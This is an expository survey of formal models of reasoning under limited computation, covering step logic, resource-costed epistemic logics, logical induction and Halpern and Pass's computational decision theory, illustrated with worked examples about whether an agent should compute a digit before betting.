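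The last column lags by one moment because the agent takes time to look through its beliefs, and adding "I don't know that the box is full" during the search would change the set being searched. Since there are infinitely many sentences that the agent doesn't know, the rule covers only those that appear as parts of its present beliefs. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis apply the rule to an example from the computer scientist Robert Moore, in which someone reasons that they would know if they had a brother, notices that they know of none, and concludes that they have none.

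Step logic can also handle mistakes, which an agent needs to do if its programs sometimes have bugs. In ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an agent with two conflicting beliefs would come to believe everything. Suppose a second program prints 5, and at time 6 the agent believes both that the digit is 4 and that it is not. At time 7 it records the contradiction, and at time 8 it stops carrying either belief forward. One of them may return if other beliefs imply it.

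Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis designed step logic with a harder problem in mind, which they do not solve in the 1990 paper. In this problem, Dudley has to save Nell from an approaching train, and every second he spends planning leaves him one less to act. A follow-up paper, *Stop the World! I Want to Think!*, argues that planning is itself an action and should not be treated as something separate. *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem* applies the logic to a puzzle in which each of three men works out the colour of a spot on his own forehead, partly from how long the others have stayed silent.

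### Rules as actions with a price

A step-logic agent draws every conclusion it can at every step. The computer scientist Ho Ngoc Duc instead made reasoning something that an agent may or may not do. He wrote ⟨F⟩ for "after some reasoning" and replaced the principle that agents know whatever follows from their knowledge by modus ponens with

K(A → B) → (KA → ⟨F⟩KB)

where K means "the agent knows". An agent that knows A and knows that A implies B can come to know B, but need not know it yet. In the same way, it can come to know any tautology of propositional logic without knowing all of them now.

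Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, object that ⟨F⟩ shows that reasoning takes effort but not how much. The rules of noughts and crosses imply a strategy that never loses, and the rules of chess imply a best strategy. Duc's agent can reach both "after some reasoning", although many adults know the first and nobody had found the second when Artemov and Kuznets wrote.

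Duc later added numbers, so that the logic could express that an agent can know something within n steps. He also expected a rational agent to work out how hard certain problems are, and to infer from this when it could know the answer. This is close to the second of the five tests, which requires a forecast of how much computation a problem will take. But Artemov and Kuznets point out that these amounts come from functions Duc leaves unspecified, and Klassen and colleagues add that users of the logic have to supply them.

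Rasmussen attaches a price to each rule. In his notation, ⟨R⟩^λ A means that A is true after some application of rule R, at cost λ. One of his theorems, with three different rules, is

K¬¬A ∧ K(A → B) → ⟨DN⟩^ν ⟨MP⟩^μ ⟨CI⟩^κ K(A ∧ B)

Suppose someone knows "it is not the case that it is not raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off". They can cancel the double negation (DN), apply modus ponens (MP) and join the results (CI) to conclude "it is raining and the match is off". If the steps take one, two and one seconds respectively, reaching this conclusion takes four seconds.

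Rasmussen sets two requirements for such a logic. An agent's knowledge should not be closed under any rule except the trivial one from A to A. But an agent that knows a rule and its premises should be able to infer the conclusion if it has enough resources. His logic meets the first requirement because no axiom leads directly from known premises to a known conclusion, and the second because an agent with enough resources can always reach the conclusion by applying the rule. Elga and Rayo's chain of obvious steps is no longer a problem, since each step uses resources and a long chain may need more than the agent has.

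The axioms also assume that the agent never forgets and that nothing else changes while it thinks. Rasmussen concedes that both assumptions are often implausible. The second is a problem for an agent with a deadline, because a fact such as "the offer is still open" can become false during the calculation.

Rasmussen gave axioms for his approach but no models based on worlds. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, supplied models for it, including one that uses impossible worlds and tracks resource use. Solaki (2021), in *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, develops this into a family of logics. The agent considers some worlds that omit consequences of what is true in them. Applying a rule changes which worlds the agent considers and uses up some of its resources, so it can apply a rule only if it has enough resources left.

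Suppose the agent with the printout uses one reasoning step each time it applies modus ponens. Before it reasons, all of its worlds list the four observed sentences, but some do not list "the digit is 4". The first step removes any world that lists the opposite and adds the sentence to the remaining worlds that lack it. In two steps, the agent can learn that the digit is 4 and that it is not 7, but it needs a third to learn that the box is full. Bjerring's argument forced a choice between worlds that respect simple inferences and worlds that do not. Here, worlds can lack the conclusions of simple inferences until the agent draws them, and the agent is competent because it can draw them.

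### Effort measured in cases

Klassen and colleagues measure effort by how many cases an agent has to distinguish, building on *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* (Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque, 2004). They write BₖA to mean that the agent can confirm A with at most k units of effort. Level 0 covers what the agent can get from its information by very simple steps, such as joining two beliefs with "and". To confirm A at a higher level k, the agent picks a basic sentence p and confirms A at level k − 1 twice, first supposing that p is true and then supposing that p is false.

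By this measure, Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p), is at level 1. If p is true, the law is true because its conclusion is. If p is false, then p → q is true, so (p → q) → p is false, and the law is true because its condition is false. The first-year student who has yet to fill in the four-row truth table could therefore prove the law by checking two cases, without considering whether q is true.

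Each level contains every sentence from the level before it. Every sentence at any level follows from the agent's information, and if that information is finite, every sentence that follows from it is at some level. A program can check whether a sentence is at a fixed level in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. This requires each piece of information to be a list of alternatives, which is reasonable for a large stock of simple facts. An agent could use such a program, so this logic is the strongest so far on the fifth test.

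The measure suits puzzles better than long calculations. Someone could write out the calculation of the 10,000th digit as a very long list of simple conditionals, each of which yields one more bit from earlier ones. The agent would never have to consider two cases, so the digit would be at level 0 along with the starting facts, even though the checking program would still have to go through the whole list.

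The logic also does not determine how much effort an agent should spend on reasoning. Klassen and colleagues leave this to some other mechanism in the agent, and give an example of what it would have to handle. An instructor truthfully tells a class that the exam needs only the first five chapters and should be easy. A student stuck in a long derivation can presumably conclude that there is a shorter way. Their agents cannot draw this conclusion because the logic does not let them reason about their own beliefs.

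### A test for omniscience

Artemov and Kuznets think any rule that sorts sentences only into known and unknown will fail, because long proofs consist of simple steps. They propose comparing the size of a claim to know something with the size of a proof of it.

A logic passes the *weak* test if, whenever "the agent knows F" is a valid claim in it, F has a proof whose size is at most some fixed polynomial in the size of the whole claim. It passes the *strong* test if a program can also construct the proof from the claim in polynomial time. Both tests use the size of the whole claim, and not just of F, because stating a theorem such as Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't help anyone prove it. Someone who claims to know the Four Colour Theorem and supplies the formal proof produced by the Coq proof assistant makes a much longer claim, but that proof contains enough information for another computer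 to check the theorem.

In the standard logic of knowledge, "the agent knows F" is only one symbol longer than F, so passing the weak test would require every tautology to have a proof not much longer than the tautology. Artemov and Kuznets show that this would make the complexity classes NP and co-NP equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. Duc's logic fails the test for the same reason, because his "after some reasoning" operator adds only a fixed number of symbols.

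They then add information to the claim until it passes. In one logic, KₙF means that n steps are enough to know F, and the claim counts as n symbols longer than F. Learning an axiom takes one step. If learning "if A then B" takes m steps and learning A takes n, then learning B takes m + n + 1. If each of the four sentences the agent observed takes one step to learn, then "the digit is 4" takes three steps, "the digit is not 7" takes five and "the box is full" takes seven. This logic passes the weak test if the size of a proof is its number of lines. If the claim also records how the steps fit together and which kind of axiom each branch starts from, a program can rebuild the proof and the logic passes the strong test. The result is a form of *justification logic*, in which each claim to know something includes the reasons for it.

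The test is a good way to check whether a logic hides how much computation reasoning takes. It is less helpful to an agent deciding whether to reason, because a claim that passes the strong test already contains directions for the proof. An agent that has the claim has already done the search and only has to check the proof.

### The price without the odds

To plan with a step-counting logic, an agent would ask what it would know after seven steps. In both Rasmussen's logic and Artemov and Kuznets's, whatever the agent would know after reasoning is true. So if it knew that after seven steps it would know the digit is 4, it could conclude at once that the digit is 4, without taking the seven steps. A useful forecast has to leave the result open, as in "after seven steps I will know which digit it is". These logics can express this as ten possibilities joined by "or", but not how likely each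 one is.

Without odds, the agent can't tell whether a computation is worth its cost. Suppose finding out whether the box is full takes three steps at $1 each. If the agent's credence that the digit is x is 0.1, the gain from knowing is $10 and the agent should compute. If its credence is 0.02, the gain is $2 and it should not. The algorithmic version has the same problem, because an algorithm that runs out of time returns "?" for both "the digit is x" and "the digit is not x", although a bet on the second should be far more attractive.

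The number of steps may underestimate how much reasoning an agent needs to learn a fact. Artemov and Kuznets point out that "knowable in n steps" assumes the agent picks the right steps. An agent might follow a useless line of argument and not have learned the fact after n steps, so to plan, it would also need to know how well it searches.

Most of these models also take the viewpoint of someone watching the agent. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis use separate theories for the agent and the scientist who studies it. In their simplest version, the scientist's theory determines whether the agent believes any given sentence at any given moment. The agent in their most advanced version can reason about time and its past beliefs, but has no comparable theory of its future beliefs. The obvious way for it to predict what it will believe at time 4 is to copy the scientist's calculation, but that means deriving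 the same sentences in the same order, so it would have to do the reasoning it was trying to predict.

These models do fairly well on the third test, within limits. They describe how a new result spreads to other beliefs, and step logic can withdraw beliefs that turn out to conflict. But beliefs in these models only change from unknown to known or back, so the models cannot represent a partial result that makes the box more likely to be full without settling whether it is. On the fourth test, a step-logic agent can at least record that it has not yet computed something, which matters if the game's host punishes computing. None of the logics ranks policies, though, because none includes preferences.

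These approaches vary on the fifth test. Klassen and colleagues' levels take little computation to check when k is small. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis programmed their simplest logic on an IBM PC-AT, and the program slowed severely after only a few steps because so many tautologies had piled up. They concluded that a realistic agent should work with a small number of active beliefs at a time.

### Attempts to add probability

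Putting probabilities on the worlds of an algorithmic model doesn't change what the agent knows, because the algorithm's answers don't depend on the worlds or their weights. Halpern and Pucella therefore leave algorithmic knowledge out of their comparison of probabilistic models. Solaki's 2021 thesis ranks worlds from more to less plausible, so that agents can hold beliefs of different strengths and respond to sources of different reliability. But a ranking doesn't determine an expected utility. An agent that finds a full box more plausible than an empty one should take the box unseen if its credence in "full" is 0.9, but not if it is 0.45 and the rest is spread over several less plausible ways for the box to be empty. Solaki lists probabilistic reasoning as future work, and the version for credences that Rasmussen developed with Bjerring doesn't supply the agent's starting credence of 0.1.

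One could put weights on Solaki's worlds, as in the ten-world model. Her budget would then also limit which computations the agent can carry out. But the credences would come from the modeller's choice of weights, not from the reasoning steps.

Ellis and Spiegler's 2026 model of limited belief propagation, by contrast, starts with a full set of probabilities. In the earlier example of three switches, each switch after the first copies the one before it. Suppose the third switch is equally likely to be up or down, and the agent can choose between a sure $60 and a bet that pays $100 if it is up. An agent that can take only one step learns nothing about the third switch from seeing the first, so it takes the $60 either way. An agent that can take two steps learns the third switch's position and expects ½ × $100 + ½ × $60 = $80, so the extra step is worth $20.

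A modeller can work out this figure, but the one-step agent cannot, because it would have to foresee that another step would move its credence about the third switch from one half to 0 or 1. That requires the inference the agent fails to make. The model also starts from the correct probabilities, and the correct probability that the 10,000th digit is x is either 0 or 1.

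## Probabilities for claims not yet proved or refuted

An agent with a step-counting logic may know that an answer is seven steps away but not know how to bet on it before then. To bet, it needs credences, but the standard laws of probability require it to be certain about every logical fact. Philosophers have tried to weaken those laws. More recently, computer scientists have designed processes that produce credences and improve them as they compute.

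### Weaker laws of probability

In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed tying coherence to what a person knows rather than to what is logically true. He called a claim possible for a person if the person does not know it to be false. Coherence then requires credence 1 only for claims the person knows. The credences in two claims must add up to the credence in "one or the other" only if the person knows that the claims exclude each other. Hacking also denied that people know everything that follows from what they know.

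In the digit case, the agent knows that the digit has exactly one of ten values, so its ten credences must add up to 1. It does not know which one, so each credence can be 0.1. Once the agent learns the digit from the program's output, its credence in that value must rise to 1.

Pettigrew builds a fuller theory on Hacking's idea. As in the ten-world model, the agent has coherent credences over the worlds it has not ruled out, and it conditionalises when it learns a logical fact. Pettigrew thinks logical ignorance is irrational only in some cases, but that an ideal agent with unlimited computing power and memory is still required to be logically omniscient. The digit case suggests why the cost of computing should matter. Not computing the digit is sensible at $15 but a mistake at $4, and if computing is free, the agent has no excuse. However, the theory still needs an account of which inconsistent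 worlds an agent may leave open, and Bjerring's result shows that such an account is hard to give.

I. J. Good, who proposed the all-knowing accomplice, also let credences change through thought alone and called them *dynamic probabilities*. For example, a chess program revises its estimate that White will win as it searches further, even though the position and the rules stay the same. Good's weakened law requires equal credences for equivalent sentences only once the agent has proved them equivalent. An agent can therefore have different credences in "heads" and in the earlier riddle about 8,051 until it finds the number's factors, after which the two credences must match.

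*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that we can't expect credences formed with limited computing power to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation. On this view, Halpern and Pass are wrong to ask agents for ordinary probabilities about the outputs of unfinished computations. This view seems too strict for small problems. An agent can easily check that ten credences of 0.1 add up to 1, and they cause no trouble until someone checks whether they are consistent with the rest of arithmetic.

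In Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal, the agent has credences only in a limited set of sentences, and these only have to respect the logical relations it can establish within that set. Suppose the set contains the ten possible values of the digit, "the box is full", and combinations of these. Credences of 0.1 for each value and 0.9 for a full box are then coherent, because the calculation of the digit uses thousands of sentences outside the set. But if the agent adds all those sentences and is certain of every rule, the only coherent credences are 0 and 1. Considering more sentences would then require the agent to have the right answer before doing the calculation.

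Daniel Garber, in 1983, kept the standard laws of probability but treated "T entails E" as an atomic sentence, whose internal structure those laws ignore, so an agent can be unsure of it. One extra rule gives the sentence its meaning by requiring the credence in "T, and T entails E" to equal the credence in "T, and T entails E, and E". Suppose an agent is sure of T, the rule for extracting square roots, and has credence 0.1 that T entails "the digit is 4". If the program prints 4, the agent conditionalises on the entailment, and the extra rule raises its credence in "the digit is 4" to 1.

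Garber wanted to explain how a theory can gain support from facts that everyone already knows. Astronomers had measured an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein showed that general relativity implied it. For someone already certain of the oddity, conditionalising on it changes nothing, but that person can still learn that the theory entails it. Suppose a physicist has credence 0.2 in the theory, and gives the entailment a probability of 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.2 if it is false. Learning that the entailment holds raises the physicist's credence in the theory to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.16), or about 0.43. Garber's rules allow this rise but do not require it. They also assume that the agent knows every logical truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not", so the student with the unfinished truth table would already be certain of Peirce's law.

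All these proposals allow the agent credence 0.1 that the digit is 4, but they also allow credence 0.91 in 4 and 0.01 in each other value. If x is 4, an agent with the latter credences values the box at $18 and takes the $100. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) criticize Hacking's approach on this point, because it relaxes the laws until someone proves an implication but doesn't specify what the credences should be before then.

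### What makes 0.1 the better credence

It is hard to say what is wrong with a credence of 0.91 that a particular digit is 4, especially if the digit turns out to be 4. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, concludes that we cannot meaningfully assess uncertainty about one question in isolation. The best answer to a single question is the truth, and a program with that answer written into it can output it with almost no computation. MacFie therefore assesses a method of assigning credences over a whole class of questions.

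One way to score a method's credences is to penalise each by the square of its distance from the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Suppose the questions ask whether various remote digits are 4, and one in ten of them is. A method that always answers 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. A method that always answers 0.91 has an average penalty of about 0.75. Computing every digit reduces the penalty to zero but may take far too long. MacFie's simplest way to handle this trade-off is to limit computing time and look for the most accurate method within the limit. If no method within the limit can predict the digits, always answering 0.1 is best.

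The choice of class affects the result, as MacFie admits. For example, the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 belongs to the class of all digits of that number, but also to the class of its first 10,000 digits, which a program could store in a table. Setting the time limit in advance also leaves out the agent's own question of whether a more accurate credence is worth a longer computation.

### Why no program can be fully coherent

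If a theory is consistent and rich enough to describe computations, no program can give every sentence a credence that fits with everything the theory implies. *Peano arithmetic*, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is rich enough.

Suppose a program C could compute coherent credences for a theory that proves the output of every program that stops. C must then give credence 1 to every true sentence about such an output and credence 0 to every false one. Now write a program Q that runs C to get its credence in the sentence "Q prints 0", then prints 1 if that credence is above one half and 0 otherwise. (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own text.) If Q prints 1, the sentence is false and C's credence should have been 0. If Q prints 0, the sentence is true and C's credence should have been 1. C is wrong in both cases, and it cannot avoid the error by running Q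 to check, because Q begins by running C.

A program can still approach coherence in the limit by revising its credences for ever, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable process can both do this and approach certainty about every generalisation whose instances are all true. They give up the second property. MacFie recalls an example from the logician Kurt Gödel, the claim that for every n there is a digit other than 0 between the n-th and the n²-th digits of π. Gödel thought the probability of this claim approaches 1 as we check it for larger and larger n. If the claim is true but the theory used by Garrabrant and colleagues cannot prove it, their process never approaches certainty about it, however many digits it checks.

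### A market in sentences

The Dutch book argument requires credences that no bettor can exploit. This requires omniscience, because any bettor who knows a logical fact that the agent doesn't can take the agent's money. Garrabrant and colleagues instead require credences that no bettor with limited computing power can exploit forever. They picture the credences as prices in a market that runs for an unlimited number of days.

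- A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
- Each day, a program sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A price of 10 cents represents a credence of 0.1.
- A theorem prover keeps a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- Traders buy and sell shares at the day's prices. Each trader is a program whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

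Some sentences never appear on the list, so the shares need a value even if they never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate the shares' value in each *world*, which they define as an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. On day n, they consider every world that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the list true. Like the impossible worlds of earlier sections, many of these worlds break the laws of arithmetic, and the list rules out more of them as it grows.

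Let Tᵢ stand for everything a trader buys, sells, pays and receives on day i, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the total value of its holdings in world W after n days. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, across every day n and every world W that fits that day's list, are bounded below but not above. The trader's possible winnings then grow without limit while it risks only a fixed sum. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

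Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share a day, and once the sentence is on the list, it gains 50 cents on each share. Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the list includes "A or B" but never settles A or B separately. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5 on shares worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

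Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their program works through a list of all traders, gives them budgets, and merges them into a single trading firm in which later traders count for less. On day n, the program searches for prices at which the firm's trades that day can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. These gains add up to at most $1 over all days, so the firm cannot exploit the market. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader can.

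"Logical Induction" requires traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, which ensures that such prices exist. Consider the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". At 49 cents it is true and a share is worth $1, but at 50 cents it is false and a share is worthless. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it would trade at every price. If it changes its orders gradually, there is a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells. When sentences like this come up every day, a logical inductor's prices for them approach 50 cents.

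### How traders find the price of a digit

Suppose that on day n the market prices the sentence "the 10ⁿ-th digit of the square root of 2 is 7". The sentence is short even when n is large, but computing the digit soon takes far longer than any trader has. Suppose also that 7 comes up one time in ten, and that no trader can pick out days on which it is more or less common.

If the price keeps falling to 6 cents, a trader can buy a share, wait until the theorem prover settles that digit, and buy another the next time the price is low. Each share costs 6 cents and pays an average of 10, for a profit of about $40 per thousand shares. The trader holds only one unsettled share at a time, so it never risks much. The theorem prover may take a long time to settle each digit, but the market never closes, so the profit has no limit. If the price keeps rising to 15 cents, another trader can profit by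 selling. Neither strategy can work against a logical inductor, so its price for the n-th sentence on day n must approach 10 cents. Each sentence's own price still eventually goes to $0 or $1.

If a quick method can predict something about the digits, traders will use it. For example, if a fast program revealed whether each digit is odd, the price of 7 would approach 20 cents on days with an odd digit and zero on the others.

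Traders also make the prices of related sentences consistent. If a market kept pricing a sentence at $0.30 and its denial at $0.90, matching the credences in the earlier example, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.20 and later pay out only $1. Suppose a program can quickly write down a fixed number of sentences for each day, exactly one of which is true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the total price of each day's sentences approaches $1 over time, even on days when nobody can yet tell which one is true.

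Prices can also become accurate long before proofs are found. If a quick program generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the n-th theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the theorem's shortest proof is extremely long. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

Logical inductors do fairly well on the third test, because new proofs also change the prices of related sentences. An agent can condition a logical inductor on a new axiom consistent with its theory, and the result is another logical inductor. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that the way prices change from day to day is not very transparent.

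### Prices for future prices

An agent deciding whether to compute needs to know what it is likely to believe afterwards. A logical inductor is itself a program, so its future prices are logical facts, and it can price sentences about them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its present price for a sentence approaches the average it expects for a later day. If φₙ is the n-th sentence in a quickly generated sequence and f(n) is the later day, then

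Crₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Cr_f(n)(φₙ)]

where Eₙ is the expectation on day n and the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. For a digit, the inductor can expect its price of 10 cents to go to $1 or to zero with matching odds, which makes computing worth $10 as before.

An agent's credence in a sentence can equal the average credence it expects to have later, even if it expects to reason badly. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an agent with credence 0.5 in a sentence that is sure it will end with credence 0 if the sentence is true and credence 1 if it is false. Its expected later credence is still 0.5, but it should prefer not to learn the answer. Logical inductors avoid this problem because they learn to trust their later credences. Roughly, a logical inductor's present credence in a sentence is at least p, conditional on its later credence being above p. This is close to the condition in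 Skyrms's proof that thinking never hurts when it uses no resources.

The result holds only if the agent learns the later price slightly imprecisely. For example, the sentence might be "my price for this sentence on day 100 will be below 50 cents". If the agent learns that this price will be exactly 50 cents, it can tell that the sentence is false, so it should not adopt its later credence of 0.5.

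The second test also requires a forecast of how long a computation will take. A logical inductor can assign a probability to the sentence "This program stops within a million steps." If a quick program generates a sequence of programs that all stop, the inductor learns to expect them to stop. If none ever stops, it learns not to expect them to stop within any computable time limit. An agent might use such probabilities to estimate the chance that its program will finish before the offer lapses. But as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out, the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation the reasoner itself will need for a task. Garrabrant and colleagues add that their algorithm doesn't choose what to think about, so it won't give the digit more time when money depends on it.

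### What happens on day 4

The 10,000th digit comes up on day 4, since 10⁴ is 10,000. The theorem about digits applies only as n grows without limit, so it guarantees nothing about day 4. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. They give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23. An agent that had to commit on that day would have absurd credences even though it was following a logical inductor.

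No program can calculate, for every sentence, how long to wait for a good price. If one could, then for any sentence and any margin of error, it would give a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then search for a proof of the sentence while also trying smaller and smaller margins, looking for a price that is outside the margin after the given day. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough. We could therefore decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which is impossible for a consistent theory that can describe computations.

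The known algorithm is also extremely slow. It considers more traders each day and finds prices by brute-force search. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" and say they don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which has influenced practical methods even though no computer can carry it out in full. The comparison is a reasonable defence of the theory, but an agent that used the algorithm to decide whether to compute one digit would fail the fifth test badly.

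It is also unclear how an agent should choose actions using these prices. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that maximising expected utility, the obvious approach, fails because it is difficult to judge actions the agent does not take. Suppose the inductor prices a full box, given that the agent takes it, at 1 cent. The agent then never takes the box, so no trader can profit by correcting the price, and the agent goes on refusing a box worth $180. Having the agent occasionally act at random would solve this, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a theory of rationality should require it. A later proposal, which avoids some other problems, has the agent choose a whole policy using an inductor's early prices.

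### Learning which promises to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues drop credences and have the agent learn directly from rewards. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives the actual reward. It has a list of *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

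1. On average, its estimates do not exceed its rewards in the long run.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It has to test the hypothesis again and again by following its recommendation, and the total reward on those tests has to fall further and further short of the total promised.

Suppose the agent faces a series of boxes like the one in the digit case, each depending on a later digit. The digits are too hard for any hypothesis to predict, and nine boxes in ten are full.

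| Hypothesis | Promise | Average reward in tests | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure money | $100 | $100 | Its estimate must be at least $100 |
| Take the box | $179 | $180 | Its estimate must be at least $179 |
| Take the box | $195 | $180 | It may reject the hypothesis |

The second hypothesis does slightly better than it promises, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. The same is true for any promise below $180, so the agent's estimates must reach about $180 in the long run. The first condition requires its rewards to match its estimates, and it can earn that much only by taking the box almost every time. The agent ends up choosing as if it had credence 0.1 that each box is empty, although it has no credences. Oesterheld and colleagues work through a similar example with binary digits of π.

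They also show how to build such an agent using an auction. In each round, the hypotheses bid the rewards they promise, up to the limit of their wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward. The hypothesis that promises $195 loses an average of $15 each time it wins, so it soon runs out of money. But every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. The total allowance paid per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit, so it can eventually afford another test.

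To run the auction, the agent needs only slightly more computing time than each hypothesis gets per round: that amount multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is necessary except in trivial cases. Their agent needs far less computing time than the known logical inductor, so it does much better on the fifth test.

The inductive agent can also handle outcomes that depend on its own program. Suppose the host offers a choice between $100 and a box that contains $200 if the agent's program would take the $100, and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that knew it would take the $100 would know the box was full and so take the box instead, which is a contradiction. The inductive agent considers only the rewards it receives. Since the box is empty whenever the agent takes it, the agent learns to take the $100.

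The agent could learn in the same way whether computing is worth its cost. Suppose a slower program can find each digit, and we add "compute, then choose" to the options, subtracting the program's cost from the reward. If the program costs $4, this option earns $186 on average and the agent learns to compute. If it costs $15, the option earns $175 and the agent learns to take the box without computing. The agent would also learn to do this if the host emptied the box whenever the agent computed.

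However, the fourth test requires a ranking of policies before the agent starts, and this agent has none because it learns all this by experience. It also considers only the current round's reward, so it ignores any effect of its choice on later offers. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that their agent may bet badly on digits at first. They argue that no theory could tell an agent how best to use ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds to accept on a particular conjecture. If the agent faces only one box and must commit before opening it, it has no tests to learn from.

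## Choosing a program before running it

An agent that faces a single box has no earlier rounds to learn from, so before it runs a computation, it needs credences about what the computation will return and how many resources it will use. Halpern and Pass build a decision theory on these credences. Their agent chooses a program, the program determines the action, and the resources the program uses reduce the agent's utility.

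### The parts of the model

The main example is a quiz in which the agent sees a number and is asked whether it is prime. The agent wins $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and wins $1 for saying "pass". It has no computer, so testing a large number takes real effort.

A *computational decision problem* has eight parts:

- a set S of states, which cover everything the agent is unsure about;
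- a set T of inputs, here the numbers that might come up;
- a set A of actions, here "prime", "not prime" and "pass";
- a probability Pr(s, t) for each combination of a state and an input;
- a set of programs that the agent can choose from;
- a complexity function C, where C(M, s, t) is the complexity of running program M on input t in state s;
- an output function O, where O(M, s, t) is the action that M picks on that input in that state;
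- a utility function u, where u(s, t, a, c) is the utility of action a at complexity c.

Complexity is a single number. It can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program or even the difficulty of thinking of it. The expected utility of a program M is

Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)), summing over all states and inputs,

and the agent picks the program with the highest total. Passing is on the list too, as a program that says "pass" whatever the number is. So although Schwarz grouped this model with the view that agents choose a process before they choose an act, acting at once and calculating first compete directly in it.

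Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, explain that a program's output and running time must depend on the state, even though both are mathematical facts, because the agent can be uncertain about them. Once the agent has seen the number, the best program is certain to be either the one that outputs "prime" and halts or the one that outputs "not prime" and halts. The agent doesn't know which, or how long a serious test would take. The states represent both kinds of ignorance, and some of them are impossible. For example, the agent may give weight to a state where 8,051 is prime, although it isn't, or to one where a program that needs two million steps halts after one million.

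The weights of the states must add up to 1, but the model barely constrains them otherwise. An agent could be nearly certain that one program will output "prime" and that another, identical except for a first step that does nothing, will output "not prime".

### When answering beats passing

Suppose the agent has credence q that a program will give the right answer, and running it costs c dollars. The program is then worth 1,000q − 1,000(1 − q) − c, or 2,000q − 1,000 − c. This is more than the $1 for passing if

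q > (1,001 + c) / 2,000.

A free program is worth running only if it is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. For a program that costs $100, the threshold is 55.05 percent, and a program that costs more than $999 is never worth running.

The most accurate program may not be the best. Suppose the number is as likely to be prime as not. For $10 the agent can run a quick test that finds a factor in 60 percent of the numbers that have one, and answer "prime" if the test finds nothing. For $500 it can run a full test that is always right.

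| Program | Chance of a right answer | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "prime" at once | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Pass | None given | $0 | $1 |
| Quick test | 80% | $10 | $590 |
| Full test | 100% | $500 | $500 |

The agent should run the quick test. If the full test cost only $300, it would be worth $700 and the agent should run that instead.

Halpern and Pass expect many people to pass on all but the simplest numbers. But with these prizes, an agent that values each dollar equally would pass without computing only if its credence in "prime" were between 0.4995 and 0.5005. It shouldn't pass on a random number below 2⁴⁰, because only about one such number in 27 is prime, so always saying "not prime" wins about $925 on average. People who pass presumably fear losing $1,000 more than they want to win it.

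*Algorithmic Rationality* uses payoffs that fit the intuition better: $2 for a right answer, a $1,000 loss for a wrong one and $1 for passing. Answering now beats passing only if the agent is more than about 99.9 percent sure. If the quick test finds no factor, the credence that the number is prime is only 5/7, so the agent should pass. The test is still useful when it finds a factor, but it is now worth only 30 cents before subtracting the cost of running it.

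The same kind of calculation can determine how much evidence a program should read. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent guesses a hidden bit from a series of unreliable signals and pays for each signal it reads. Suppose each signal is right 70 percent of the time and costs $2, and a correct guess wins $100. A program that reads one signal and follows it is worth $68. Reading three signals and going with the majority is worth $72.40, five about $73.70, and seven about $73.40. If the agent has to fix the number in advance, it should read five and ignore the rest. Psychologists have observed that people give too much weight to early evidence, and Halpern and Pass suggest that the effort of absorbing evidence could explain this.

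### Half of a safe's combination

In the earlier example of the safe, the first 20 digits of the 40-digit combination reveal nothing about the $1,000,000 secret, but knowing them changes which program is best. The model adds this effect to the usual value of information.

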